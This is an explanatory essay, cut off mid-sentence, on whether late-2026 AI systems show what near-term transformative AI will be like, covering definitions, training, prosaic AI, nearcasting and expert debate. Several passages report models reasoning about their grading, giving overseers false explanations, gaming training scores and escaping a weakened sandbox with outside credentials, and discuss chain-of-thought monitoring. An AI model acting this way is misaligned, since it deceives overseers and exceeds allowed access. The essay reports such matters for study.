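# Whether today's AI systems show what near-term transformative AI will be like

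## What the question asks

Transformative AI means artificial intelligence powerful enough to change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Some people expect it very soon. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the RAND Corporation, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note that some credible forecasters, including heads of leading AI laboratories, expect human-level AI in one to four years. Anyone who accepts such a forecast and wants to prepare has to predict what the AI will be like, including how its developers will train it, whether people will be able to follow its reasoning, what it will be bad at, and who will be able to afford it. Transformative AI doesn't exist yet, so people can only study today's systems, and experts disagree about how closely the coming ones will resemble them.

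### Transformative, soon, character

The usual definition is Holden Karnofsky's, from his time at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, gave a rough version and a detailed one. Roughly, the term covers any AI that brings about a transition on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution, or a larger one. In the detailed version, any one of these is enough:

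- AI that could do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing a technology that goes on to drive such a transition.
- AI that could do, unaided and for about the cost of human workers, the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs or more than half of its wages.
- An AI technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that itself becomes the main driver of such a transition.

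Open Philanthropy later published a note to stress the "extremely large magnitude" of the change it meant by "transformative", since other people use the word for much smaller changes.

The whole definition concerns what the AI does to the world or could do in it. Karnofsky left open how the system works and allowed for one that lacks many human abilities. His later *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?* focuses on systems that can automate essentially all the human activities that speed up science and technology, again without specifying how.

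Today's systems fall short of that, though by less than they used to. StartupCafe's *Anthropic lansează modelul AI Fable 5.2* reports Anthropic's claim that AI writes over 90% of its code under its engineers' supervision. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger thezvi, cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that AI speeds up AI research and development inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and perhaps as much as 3. That is a large effect for a tool, but Karnofsky's test requires systems that could do the whole job without the engineers.

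"Soon" means within about five years of late 2026, so by about the end of 2031. "Character" means what kind of system it is, and has nothing to do with a chatbot's personality. It breaks down into six properties:

- how developers train the system
- whether it reasons in a form that people can read
- where it is strong and where it is weak
- whether it can go on learning after release
- what it costs, and who can pay
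- whether people use it as a single assistant or as many cooperating agents

Forecasting what AI will be like is different from forecasting when it will arrive or how capable it will be, though people often confuse the three. Karnofsky points out that computers played superhuman chess in 1997, long before any could reliably tell pictures of dogs from pictures of cats (a public contest on that task dates from 2013). Someone in 1980 who correctly predicted superhuman chess by 2000 might well have been wrong about what the machine would be like, for instance by assuming that it could also recognise a dog.

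A date for transformative AI could refer to any of several moments. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists (probably inside the company that developed it), when products make wide use of it, and when society measurably changes. In a 2023 survey that they cite, the median AI researcher expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2047, but expected the full automation of labour only by 2116. Researchers track capability with single numbers, such as the time horizon (the length of task that a model can complete) or the Epoch Capabilities Index (one score combined from many tests), but two quite different systems can have the same number.

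### Pretraining, reinforcement learning and compute

The leading systems of 2026 begin as large neural networks, which are mathematical functions with billions of adjustable numbers, or parameters. Such a network takes in text as a series of short pieces (tokens) and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. In pretraining, developers run the network over an enormous amount of text. At each position, the training program adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability the network gives to the token that actually came next. Developers usually measure the error as the negative logarithm of that probability, which is 0.69 for a probability of one half and 4.6 for one in a hundred. Nobody writes the rules of grammar or chemistry into the network. It learns to use them because it is trained to predict text that follows them.

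Reinforcement learning comes afterwards. The network attempts tasks (a proof, a repair to a program, a reply to a customer), a scoring procedure grades each attempt, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers need a way to score answers, but they don't need a worked example of the right one. But as Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) explains, if the score misses something the researchers wanted, a model can do well on the test without behaving as they expected.

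All of this is arithmetic, and "compute" is the field's word for the amount of it. The unit is the FLOP, a single operation such as an addition or a multiplication. A common rule of thumb is that pretraining takes six FLOP per parameter per token, so pretraining a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens of text takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026) estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the last decade. The report also estimates that better methods have cut the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance in image recognition about threefold a year.

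### A frontier system in late 2026

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagship models in November 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), for example, presents one underlying model under two names: Fable, which has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, and Mythos, which is for organisations that apply for access.

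The public evidence suggests that training methods have changed little, but it gives few details. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the version before 5.2, describes a large language model, the standard term for a network pretrained on text. (A system card is the document on testing and safety that a developer publishes with a model.) thezvi found no meaningful difference between the training summary in the card for 5.2 and earlier ones. OpenAI credits its GPT-6 Astra, released in September, to advances in pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment research, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new model aces the benchmarks* (2026). But companies don't disclose exactly how they train their models. *Behold Mythos!*, an article on the earlier Claude Mythos 5, lists its parameter count, architecture, training data and methods as undisclosed. Outsiders can therefore identify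 the general type of training but can't rule out sizeable changes within it.

Before it answers, a model like Fable 5.2 generates working text called a "chain of thought". Customers cannot switch this off, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a roundup of vendors' documentation. People can read this text for signs of trouble. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers cases where the model reasons in its chain of thought about how it will be graded. It is less clear how long such monitoring will stay possible. In *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, Patience (2026) noted that the card documents a real decline in how easily people can monitor Astra's reasoning. In *Anthropic ve OpenAI, henüz yayımlamadıkları çok daha gelişmiş yapay zeka sistemlerine sahip*, the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber relayed a November Axios report that more advanced models make their reasoning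 less visible and sometimes produce false explanations to persuade human overseers. The Axios report deserves less weight than the card because it rests on unnamed sources.

Fable 5.2's strengths and weaknesses are very uneven. Anthropic reports that it solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and, in 30 hours, put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. Its system card, quoted at length by thezvi, also describes a biology exercise about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria). Of the 16 participants, 13 stated that they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model, and graders estimated that reproducing the teams' submissions without it would take 15 working days. Yet no report to date has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the card describes "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as overrating the novelty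 of small variations on existing work. A system that saves experts three weeks but is a poor judge of whether the result is new is hard to place on a scale of intelligence. thezvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* repeats the academic Ethan Mollick's term for this, "jagged AGI" (artificial general intelligence).

Today's AI systems seem to differ most from human workers in their ability to learn after release. TecAdmin gives Fable 5.2 a knowledge cutoff of June 2026 and a retirement date no earlier than November 2027, so customers may still be using it more than a year after the cutoff. New information has to go into its context window, the text it can take into account at one time, which holds a million tokens. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2025 scoring scheme, modelled on psychological tests of human abilities, that gave GPT-5 57% of the score of a well-educated adult and found critical deficits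 in long-term memory. GPT-5 is now an old model, but their review also lists learning on the job among the abilities that existing systems lack and some forecasters expect of later ones.

Using a leading AI model costs far less than building one. Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million tokens of input and $40 per million of output, down from $10 and $50 for its predecessor. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has the same price, and Alibaba's Qwen4-Max costs $1.50 and $4.50. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 English words, so an individual can afford a good deal of the best public model's output. Very few can afford to develop a rival. Sarma and colleagues, using a 2025 figure, put the AI infrastructure spending of Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta at more than $300 billion a year. Access to Mythos is also restricted. According to TecAdmin, it is available only to organisations that pass Anthropic's verification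 and to enterprise customers who use it through Claude Security, a code-scanning product.

People already use these models both as single assistants and in large groups. Astera's *Anthropic представила Claude Fable 5.2 и Mythos 5.2* describes an Anthropic experiment in which more than a thousand software agents built an operating system in eight days, with drivers, file storage, a user interface and an installer. Anthropic itself published the result, and a demonstration like this doesn't show how often such projects fail.

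### Why the answer matters

Much of what safety researchers, companies and governments know about future AI comes from experiments on present models. These experiments can inform later decisions only to the extent that later systems resemble the tested ones in the relevant respects. Suppose a laboratory finds that a monitor reading the chain of thought catches most attempts at sabotage. The finding may well carry over to a more capable system that still reasons in readable text, but it would be of almost no use to a developer whose system reasons in long strings of numbers. A finding about how people come to over-trust a fluent assistant would still apply after that change, but would lose most of its usefulness if the work moved to a thousand agents that hardly anyone talks to.

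Even for a single model, it is uncertain how well test results predict behavior in real use. Six days after publishing the Astra card, OpenAI added a caution that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

Models in the same family can differ greatly. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports a test in which Anthropic put its models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment), most of which could be solved only by escaping it. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. The rate fell more than twelvefold over three releases, with no announced change of method, so a careful study of Mythos 5 would have been a poor guide to how often Mythos 5.2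 did this. The low figure is open to some doubt, because the newest models said they suspected they were being evaluated more often than any other recent Claude model, which Anthropic says makes their behaviour in real-world settings harder to predict.

Outside researchers are also at a disadvantage because the most advanced systems have not been released. According to Exame's summary of an Axios report, employees of OpenAI and Anthropic said that their next models surpass every released system in mathematics, science and AI research, and that some of these models may never reach the public.

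### Three answers, and how experts divide

One answer is that transformative AI, if it comes soon, will be much like today's systems, because five years leave little time to invent anything else and build it at scale. Karnofsky's "nearcasting" and the researcher Paul Christiano's "prosaic AI" both refer to thinking that starts from roughly this assumption. Others hold that current methods cannot produce transformative AI, so an early arrival would require a new method, a change at least as large as the transformer, the 2017 network design behind today's language models. Even without a new method, pretraining and reinforcement learning with far more compute might yield a system whose reasoning, skills or organisation look little like those of a 2026 model.

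The RAND review, published in April 2026, sorts expert opinion along different lines.

| Group in the review | What its members expect | Date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scaling maximalists | Present designs, more compute and AI-assisted research are enough for human-level AI | Late 2020s to early 2030s |
| Paradigm shift advocates, nearer end | Scaling continues, but specific innovations in design are needed | Mid-2030s to 2040s |
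| Paradigm shift advocates, sceptical end | Deep learning (the use of many-layered neural networks) meets fundamental limits | 2050s or later |
| Economic skeptics | Capability may come fast, but regulation, robotics and organisations slow its effects | 2040s or later for economic transformation |

These groups match the three answers only loosely. Scaling maximalists agree about the method and the date but can still disagree about whether the result will resemble today's models. Paradigm shift advocates mostly give the new-method answer, but they expect transformative AI after the five-year window. If it arrived by 2031, either the new method was found earlier than they expected or no new method was needed, and we can't tell from their dates which is more likely.

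Economic skeptics mainly make a claim about timing. But Karnofsky defined transformative AI largely by its effects, so their view also affects what we should expect transformative AI to be like. If the economy takes a decade to absorb a capable system, the AI in use when the transformation happens will be several generations later than the first system that could have caused it.

Sarma and colleagues call their groups ideal types and say that individual experts may hold a mixture. Their review synthesizes published arguments, so it doesn't count how many experts hold each view. Language models drafted most of its prose, with human researchers directing and checking. The three answers can also be combined. Genewein and colleagues consider what might follow human-level AI, and they treat scaling, new paradigms, large collectives of agents and AI that improves AI as routes that may run in parallel.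 They judge the likely architecture and form of human-level systems to be "more concrete than ever (but not certain)".

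## The view that AI arriving soon will be built like today's

For about ten years, some AI safety researchers have argued that if transformative AI comes soon, its developers will probably use current methods (pretraining followed by reinforcement learning). They first made this argument to justify studying systems they could already describe.

### Prosaic AI

In a 2016 essay, Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems do what people want), considered the possibility of "prosaic AGI". This would be a system that could replicate human behaviour without anyone having discovered anything fundamentally new about how intelligence works. Developers would build it by running existing learning methods with far more compute and adjusting the details until they worked.

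Christiano put the chance that people would build prosaic AGI at more than 10%, which he considered high enough to make it a priority. He saw no convincing argument against the possibility, and he thought the previous 30 years had shown that learning algorithms with plenty of compute and data do surprisingly well against approaches that depend on understanding how to think. He also guessed that a well-informed person in 1990, if forced to write down a concrete way that AGI might work, could easily have put 10 to 20% on the same cluster of methods.

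He did expect people to learn a lot before then, including which approach works and how to design and train powerful models. But he argued that alignment researchers could start without those details, and he supported this with a simple calculation. Suppose a researcher works only on the most likely of several possible designs, which has probability p of being the right one. Learning the right design in advance could make the work at most 1/p times as productive, or twice as productive if p is one half. He didn't think familiar methods would be safe, because developers could train a system to score well on something measurable but didn't know how to train it to pursue what people actually want.

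Christiano's term "prosaic" covers more than systems built like Claude Fable 5.2. The transformer, the usual standard of comparison for a new method, appeared a year after he wrote, but it arguably brought no new theory of intelligence, so a language model built on it is still prosaic in his sense. Someone who predicts that early transformative AI will be prosaic therefore allows for another change as large as the transformer, unlike someone who predicts that it will use current methods.

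Christiano also briefly remarked in the essay that he thought prosaic AGI was much more probable if powerful AI came relatively soon, an argument that later writers developed. He guessed in 2016 that an hour of alignment work was worth perhaps ten times as much if AI arrived within 15 years (by 2031) as if it came later.

### Nearcasting

In 2022, Karnofsky turned a similar thought into a way of planning. He was trying to decide which actions would help the development of advanced AI go well, but he kept finding that an action that helped under one theory of the future did harm under another. He therefore planned around a single assumption, that transformative AI arrives in a world otherwise much like today's, and asked what people should do in that case. He called this a "nearcast", after nowcasting, in which election analysts estimate who would win if the vote took place today.

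His own nearcast makes these assumptions:

- An imaginary company, Magma, has good reason to believe that it can develop AI able to automate science and technology within about a year.
- Magma relies on what the researcher Ajeya Cotra called "human feedback on diverse tasks". Roughly, people approve or disapprove of what a model has done across a very wide range of tasks, and training makes the approved behaviour more likely.
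- Magma can hold a system back for 6 to 24 months for the sake of safety without worrying that a competitor will deploy a less safe one in the meantime.
- Better designs than the transformer may exist, but models still gain their abilities by trial and error, and people still know little about what goes on inside them.
- AI has many new commercial uses, but it can't yet fully automate research, and the world economy isn't growing by more than 30% a year (very roughly ten times its present rate).

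Karnofsky thought these assumptions were most likely to hold in worlds where transformative AI comes especially soon, because those worlds have had the least time to change. People in them would also have the least time to react, so he thought they would gain the most from planning ahead. This second point is a reason to prepare even for someone who thinks transformative AI probably won't resemble today's systems. A nearcast is therefore weak evidence that its author expects the scenario to happen. Karnofsky warned that his own nearcast implied a faster transition than he expected.

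He also worried that people may be bad at reasoning about hypothetical futures, and he expected his conclusions to deserve far less trust than good work in the natural sciences. He thought any nearcast would look silly in some ways in hindsight. Repeating the exercise every few years would show how its conclusions changed, but he didn't think even that was a good way to learn from mistakes. He compared nearcasting to predicting that the world will warm over several decades, which is reasonable, rather than predicting rain on a particular day a few weeks away. He was also more comfortable predicting what a technology would be able to do at a given price than which products people would use. By that standard, a nearcast should be more reliable about how developers train a system than about whether people use it as one assistant or as a thousand agents.

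Four years later, parts of the scenario are out of date. Developers now train models heavily on tasks that a program can score, as well as on human approval. Models also write out a chain of thought, which gives people a partial and sometimes misleading view of their reasoning. Neither change replaced large pretrained networks, so Karnofsky's assumption about the method has held up better than his assumption that people could tell little about what a model was doing.

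### Why an early arrival favours current methods

The argument that Christiano and Karnofsky both touched on concerns what people should believe about the method used to build transformative AI if they suppose, or later observe, that it came early. It doesn't predict when transformative AI will come.

Suppose that current methods can't produce transformative AI. Several things then have to happen before it arrives:

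1. Someone has to find a method that can produce it.
2. Researchers have to test the method, probably on small problems to begin with, until they have good reason to prefer it to language models.
3. Engineers have to write software for it, adapt or design chips for it, and train people to use both.
4. A company has to pay for a full-size system and work out how to make it useful.

Each of these steps takes time, and most have to happen in order. Developers have already completed them for current methods. If current methods suffice, developers need only continue to scale and refine them. Transformative AI within a few years is therefore more likely if current methods suffice than if they don't, so its early arrival would be evidence that current methods sufficed.

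Bayes' rule shows how strong the evidence would be. Write C for "current methods suffice", N for "a new method is needed" and A for "transformative AI arrives within a given number of years". Then:

P(C given A) = P(C) × P(A given C) ÷ [P(C) × P(A given C) + P(N) × P(A given N)]

The numbers below are purely an illustration. They start from even odds, so P(C) and P(N) are both 50%.

| Arrival within | Chance if current methods suffice | Chance if a new method is needed | Probability of current methods, given arrival |
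| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 years | 40% | 5% | 89% |
| 8 years | 75% | 30% | 71% |
| 15 years | 90% | 60% | 60% |

For the three-year row, the numerator is 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.20. The denominator is that plus 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025, or 0.225, and 0.20 ÷ 0.225 is about 0.89. A five-year window would fall between the top two rows.

The 89% depends heavily on the 5%, which is also the number people know least about. The result would fall to 73% if the 5% were raised to 15%. It also depends on the starting odds. Someone who gave current methods only a 10% chance, the minimum Christiano named in 2016, would move to about 47% after seeing transformative AI arrive within three years, which is a large change but still leaves them undecided.

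The rows are also cumulative, so "within 8 years" includes the first three. Under the same assumptions, the probability that transformative AI uses current methods is about 58% if it arrives between the third year and the eighth, and 33% if it arrives between the eighth and the fifteenth. The second figure is below the initial 50%, so a late arrival would be evidence for a new method.

### Why developers might stay with what they have

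Carlini writes in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* that he used to accept the sceptical argument that earlier approaches to AI, such as the hand-written rules of expert systems, also looked promising and then stalled, and that nobody reaches the moon by building taller towers. He replies that physical laws explain why towers and hot-air balloons can't reach the moon, whereas no such law is known for large language models. This is a good reason not to start with odds near zero that AI arriving soon will be built like today's, but it doesn't justify even odds, because a limit can exist before anybody has found it.

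*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from AI, assumes that the current paradigm will remain the main way of making AI more capable for the foreseeable future. It says this assumption would be wrong if progress slowed to a crawl before AI became dangerous, or if a new paradigm replaced the present one.

The company argues that growth in compute, data and algorithmic efficiency produced most past progress, that all three can plausibly keep growing at about their recent rates until 2030, and that this growth will probably keep making AI more capable. It therefore argues against expecting a slowdown. It also gives three reasons not to expect other methods to replace present ones: present methods have a long head start in expertise and investment, researchers have less reason to fund alternatives while present methods keep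 improving, and no mature alternative is nearly as promising.

In the Bayes example, the case against a slowdown raises the starting odds, and the case against replacement keeps the 5% small. But the two cases aren't independent, because the incentive to fund alternatives is weak only while scaling works. If progress stalled, companies with a great deal of money and hardware would have good reason to look elsewhere. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a 2026 blog post, predicts that frontier laboratories won't risk new paradigms while scaling language models still produces results, but that if scaling stops working, they will spend a few months trying out proposals they already have.

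There is some evidence that leading AI laboratories can change course. One participant in the debate *Do confident short timelines make sense?* describes becoming more confident of this when OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. The release suggested that the laboratories weren't too attached to their existing methods to innovate when those methods gave diminishing returns. It is only weak evidence that they could make a larger change, because OpenAI could add long reasoning to a language model, while replacing language models might require it to abandon much of what it had built.

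Google DeepMind makes this assumption partly for practical reasons. The company argues that nobody can plan effectively to reduce risk without a basic model of how developers will build AI. It accepts that many of its plans would no longer be appropriate if a new paradigm replaced the current one. A slowdown in AI progress would be less of a problem for the plan, since weaker AI would also be less dangerous.

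### How long a new method would take

People disagree most about the delay between finding a new method and using it at full scale. A short online exchange between a commenter called quinn and the researcher Steven Byrnes shows both sides. quinn had noticed that his probabilities for when AI would come lined up with his probabilities for whether it would be prosaic. He reasoned that if a radical paper supplanted the entire literature on optimization (the mathematics of adjusting a system to improve its score) tomorrow, academics and companies would need time to understand it and build on it, and programmers would need time to develop shared tools. He thought these delays together would push the result beyond anything he would call a short timeline, and he asked how flawed this reasoning was.

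Another commenter objected that the important idea might not start with a public paper. DeepMind had outperformed academic groups at predicting the shapes of proteins, which wasn't its main business. A company could develop a new approach privately and publish it only once it worked well. quinn accepted this but doubted that research becomes a product much faster inside one company than it does when it starts as a public paper.

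Byrnes, who himself expects AGI to need a new method, agreed with quinn if "short" meant two years or less, but thought eight years might be plenty for a new approach. He pointed to the field's progress in the seven years after AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that made deep learning famous. By 2019, programmers had mature software for training neural networks, Google had special chips for it, and OpenAI had GPT-2, a language model with more than a billion parameters.

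quinn replied that he had been thinking of up to ten years, and that communities of programmers move very slowly. A new programming language, for instance, can take longer than that to catch on. (He allowed that this wouldn't matter if one company developed transformative AI alone, using tools made for a few of its own teams.) Byrnes pointed out that a new family of algorithms would inherit much of what deep learning had to build from nothing, including data centres, engineers who know how to run a program across thousands of chips, and investors who think it normal to spend millions of dollars on training one model. If the first transition took seven years, the next should take less.

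quinn conceded the point. He now thought that there was a real set of possible futures in which a new method produced AGI on a short timeline. But he still considered it much smaller than the set in which AGI comes soon by prosaic means, and also much smaller than the set in which it comes late by new ones. This seems a reasonable place to end up. The original claim was that short timelines practically imply prosaic AI, and Byrnes's example is enough to refute that for a ten-year window. It does much less damage to the claim for three years.

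One weakness of the example is that seven years took the field only from AlexNet to GPT-2, which is very far from transformative AI, and another seven have now passed without transformative AI arriving. The starting point is also debatable. Counting from the invention of backpropagation in 1970, deep learning took about four decades to reach AlexNet. Yann LeCun, who works on an alternative approach, published a research plan for human-level AI in 2022 and said in a 2024 interview that carrying it out would take at least a decade and probably much longer.

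Astral Codex Ten reaches a shorter estimate with Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that the expected wait for the next event equals the time since the last one. Transformers are nine years old, so the median wait for an equally large advance is nine more years. In the post's version of the rule, if the last advance came t years ago, the chance of another within x years is x ÷ (t + x). That gives a 25% chance within three years. For an advance as large as modern deep learning, which the post dates to 2010, the chance reaches 25% after about five years. The post treats these waits as upper bounds because the number of AI researchers is growing quickly and AI may soon help them.

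It also argues that the new method would need little time to mature. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, but developers spent most of that time scaling up, and the necessary hardware now exists. A laboratory willing to bet on a new method could give it an enormous amount of compute almost at once.

For 3, 8 and 15 years, the transformer version of the rule gives chances of about 25, 47 and 63%. These figures can replace the 5, 30 and 60% in the Bayes example's table if we assume, generously, that the next such advance is the one transformative AI needs and that developers can use it at full scale immediately. The probability of current methods given arrival then becomes about 62, 61 and 59%, so it hardly depends on the date, and the conditional argument loses almost all its force. With a delay of just two years between discovery and transformative AI, the results become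 80, 65 and 60%, and an early arrival again clearly favours current methods. The argument therefore requires the delay to be a substantial part of the window, but doesn't require a new method to take decades. A delay that long relative to the window is easy to believe when the window is three years and much harder when it is ten.

Lindy's law is a crude tool for this because it uses only the date of the last advance, and it doesn't indicate whether the next advance will be the right one. Still, it gives a definite alternative to the 5%, and people who find 89% convincing should be able to explain why their number is so much lower.

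### Seven routes to an early arrival

Another approach is to list the ways transformative AI (TAI) could come early and see how many of them use current methods. Convergence Analysis' *Pathways to short TAI timelines* does this for arrival by 2035, a longer window than five years. It concentrates on two sources of rapid progress: compute scaling and recursive improvement, in which AI helps to improve AI. AI could do this directly, by doing the research, or indirectly, for instance by earning money that companies spend on more hardware.

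| Route | Does compute scaling stall? | What gets AI the rest of the way |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Straight Path | No | More compute, with quick fixes for problems such as a shortage of data |
| Rising Tide | Yes | Success attracts investment, which pays for further growth |
| New Spark | Yes | AI that does AI research keeps progress going at its present rate |
| New Engine | Yes | AI that does AI research makes progress faster |
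| Dual Engine | No | More compute and AI that does AI research, together |
| Two further routes | Neither mechanism plays a large part | A new approach to building AI which, once adopted, works relatively quickly |

Five of the seven routes therefore rest on compute scaling or recursive improvement, and two on a new approach. Convergence Analysis produced the five by working through combinations of a few assumptions, such as whether scaling stalls and whether AI begins to do AI research. A finer or coarser set of assumptions would have given a different count, so the split shouldn't be read as a probability of five in seven. Convergence Analysis doesn't single out any route as especially likely, but it argues that having so many plausible routes should make people more confident that transformative AI could come by 2035.

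A reader objected that without numbers it is hard to tell whether seven "plausibles" add up to a "likely". The author agreed that forecasts would have helped, but said a first attempt at a model had been wildly sensitive to small changes in its inputs. The objection also applies to the question of method, because someone could accept all seven routes as plausible and still think that most of the probability lies in one of the last two.

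The five routes also differ in how well they support the view that transformative AI will be built like today's. In Straight Path, developers clearly keep using current methods. In Rising Tide they probably do, because money buys more of the same. But in New Spark and New Engine, scaling is in serious trouble at the start, and automated researchers have to find a way past the obstacle. If the obstacle is a limit of language models themselves, which the report lists as a possible bottleneck, the solution might be a new method invented by an AI. The first system able to automate research would then be built like today's, but the transformative system that followed might not be. The conditional argument is also weaker for these two routes, because automated researchers could shorten the delays it depends on.

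### The same method does not mean the same behaviour

Even if the conditional argument succeeds completely, it shows only how developers will train the system. The training method gives a fair idea of what the system will cost and who can afford to develop it, but much less idea of whether people can follow its reasoning, where the system is weak, or whether it keeps learning after release. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, is a small example. OpenAI still started from a large language model, but customers now paid for a long stretch of reasoning before each answer, and safety researchers had a new kind of text to monitor.

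*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* separates the assumption that the paradigm will continue from the assumption that capability won't make large, sudden jumps unless compute or research effort does, and it gives separate evidence for each. It defines the current paradigm very broadly, as more compute and data, used through learning and search, with better algorithms to make them efficient. Its examples include large language models and AlphaGo, the program that learned to play Go at a superhuman level. Unlike AlphaGo, a language model can discuss almost any subject and explain itself in words, though the explanation may be false. The paper uses AlphaGo to illustrate how hard a human overseer may find it to tell whether an AI's move is good or bad.

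## The view that it will need a new method

Some researchers doubt that current methods can produce transformative AI. They can accept that an early arrival would be evidence that it came from current methods and still expect a new method, either because they gave current methods very low odds to begin with or because they think a new method would mature very quickly. If they are right, people who judge by today's models could be wrong about most features of the coming system, including what it costs, who can build it and how it learns.

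### Byrnes's simpler algorithm

Steven Byrnes, who told quinn that eight years might be plenty for a new approach, predicted in 2025 that language models will never scale to superintelligence. By superintelligence he means AI that works things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. He expects someone to find a fairly simple learning algorithm that will scale that far.

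He cites the human brain as evidence that such an algorithm exists. He thinks the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, is more or less a single learning algorithm, with about 100 million similar repeating units. The instructions for it have to fit into a genome of about 25,000 genes, along with those for the rest of the body. With this one brain design, people invented farming, computers and rockets, although evolution had no chance to prepare them for any of these.

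Byrnes doesn't defend his belief about language models at length, but he does explain what he thinks limits them. In his view, they get nearly all their power from imitating human text. This gives them wide abilities quickly, but he expects those abilities to level off near the limit of what people already know, even with reinforcement learning or better surrounding software. He thinks people learn differently, since someone who hears a puzzling remark usually asks what it means instead of repeating it in similar situations. Children who grow up without a grammatical language create one, as deaf children did with Nicaraguan Sign Language, whereas a language model trained on no grammatical text would never produce any.

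He makes several specific guesses about the new method:

- Developers could train a human-level system from scratch with about a thousandth of the compute used for GPT-4, or roughly 2 × 10²² FLOP. One gaming graphics card might be enough.
- Only 0 to 30 person-years of research would separate the method's first impressive results from superintelligence. *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario based on language models, puts the equivalent gap at millions of person-years.
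- In calendar time, the gap would be two years at most and possibly close to zero.
- Tens of thousands of groups around the world could build it once they knew how.

The guess of 0 to 30 person-years seems the strangest, and Byrnes supports it with a comparison to AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. AlphaZero couldn't copy human skill, so it had to learn from scratch, and the same process then took it past the best human players. Byrnes thinks a brain-like method would also get no head start from human text. Anything that could stop it from becoming superintelligent would therefore probably also stop it from becoming impressive. Language models have also raised the standard for "impressive", because few people will notice a new method until it does something that language models can't.

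If Byrnes is right, the cost of today's AI and the small number of companies that can afford to develop it are very poor guides to transformative AI. Tests would also be less informative, because a system that keeps learning might fail at a task in the laboratory and work it out later. But in 2025 Byrnes gave a range of 5 to 25 years for the arrival of such AI and was sceptical of anything shorter, so only the early end of his range falls before the end of 2031.

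### Greenblatt's replies

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, replied to Byrnes in detail. He agrees that a different method might produce advanced AI, but expects it to arrive much more gradually than Byrnes does.

Greenblatt argues that people will have a weaker version of the new method before they have a good one. An early version might need a thousand times the compute of a human lifetime to match top experts, though it would already beat them at some tasks. Making it as efficient as the brain would take a lot of research, even if the central idea were simple. He thinks a 30-page guide could explain the core of modern language models, which still took many years to develop.

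Developers could also combine the weaker version with language models, or train it partly by imitation, and they would want to because it would give them useful results earlier. They would probably first get it to work on a very large cluster of chips. Greenblatt expects that more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card, someone will use a far bigger cluster to train a system that automates large parts of AI research.

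Byrnes accepts that early versions will work badly, and claims they will work too badly to matter, so the method will still look like a minor academic interest when it is 30 person-years or less from superintelligence. He doubts that combining it with language models would help, because he thinks the cortex's learning algorithm is the important part of the brain and AI companies already know about the other useful parts. He also thinks imitation would get in the way, much as repeating whatever other people said would hinder a person's learning. He questions why efficiency would climb slowly. He argues that once researchers understood the brain's algorithm in outline, they could look up the details in about 100,000 existing neuroscience papers.

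Greenblatt and Byrnes both appeal to the history of Go. Greenblatt estimates that a program like AlphaZero needs 30 to 300 times more compute to get from a skilled human level to a strongly superhuman one, and he notes that Go programs took years to pass through the human range. Byrnes compares language models to the Go programs that came before AlphaGo, and the new method to AlphaGo and its successors. Greenblatt replied that on this comparison, language models would automate a substantial share of human work first, and the new method would then overtake them over a year or two using vast compute. That is very different from the sudden arrival Byrnes expects in a world not wildly different from that of 2025. Byrnes had called the comparison imperfect, but it is the best historical case either of them offers, and it fits Greenblatt's account better.

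Greenblatt is one of Byrnes's main critics, but he doesn't dismiss Byrnes's view completely. He thinks that the first AI to automate research will probably descend from language models, but that superintelligence may well not. He estimated that if human-level AI arrives before 2035, there is a 65% chance that language models were the key method, though he could imagine moving anywhere between 30% and 90%. For superintelligence, his figure was about 30%. He also gave about a 3% chance that a small team with fewer than 32 leading AI chips (or the equivalent) would go from unimpressive results to superintelligence within two weeks, assuming that no better-resourced group had got there first.

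Their disagreement also shows that today's systems could still offer some guidance even if transformative AI needs a new method. If Greenblatt is right about how that method would arrive, the resulting system would still be expensive, a few large companies would still control it, and it might well contain a language model.

### Sutskever, LeCun and Chollet on learning

Ilya Sutskever co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, which has raised $3 billion to pursue a different technical approach. In a November 2025 interview titled *Ilya Sutskever*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him why AI's economic effects lagged so far behind its test scores. Sutskever described a model that introduces a second bug while fixing the first, then brings back the first while fixing the second. He thinks the underlying problem is that models generalise "dramatically worse than people", meaning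 they are much worse at applying what they have learned to situations unlike their training.

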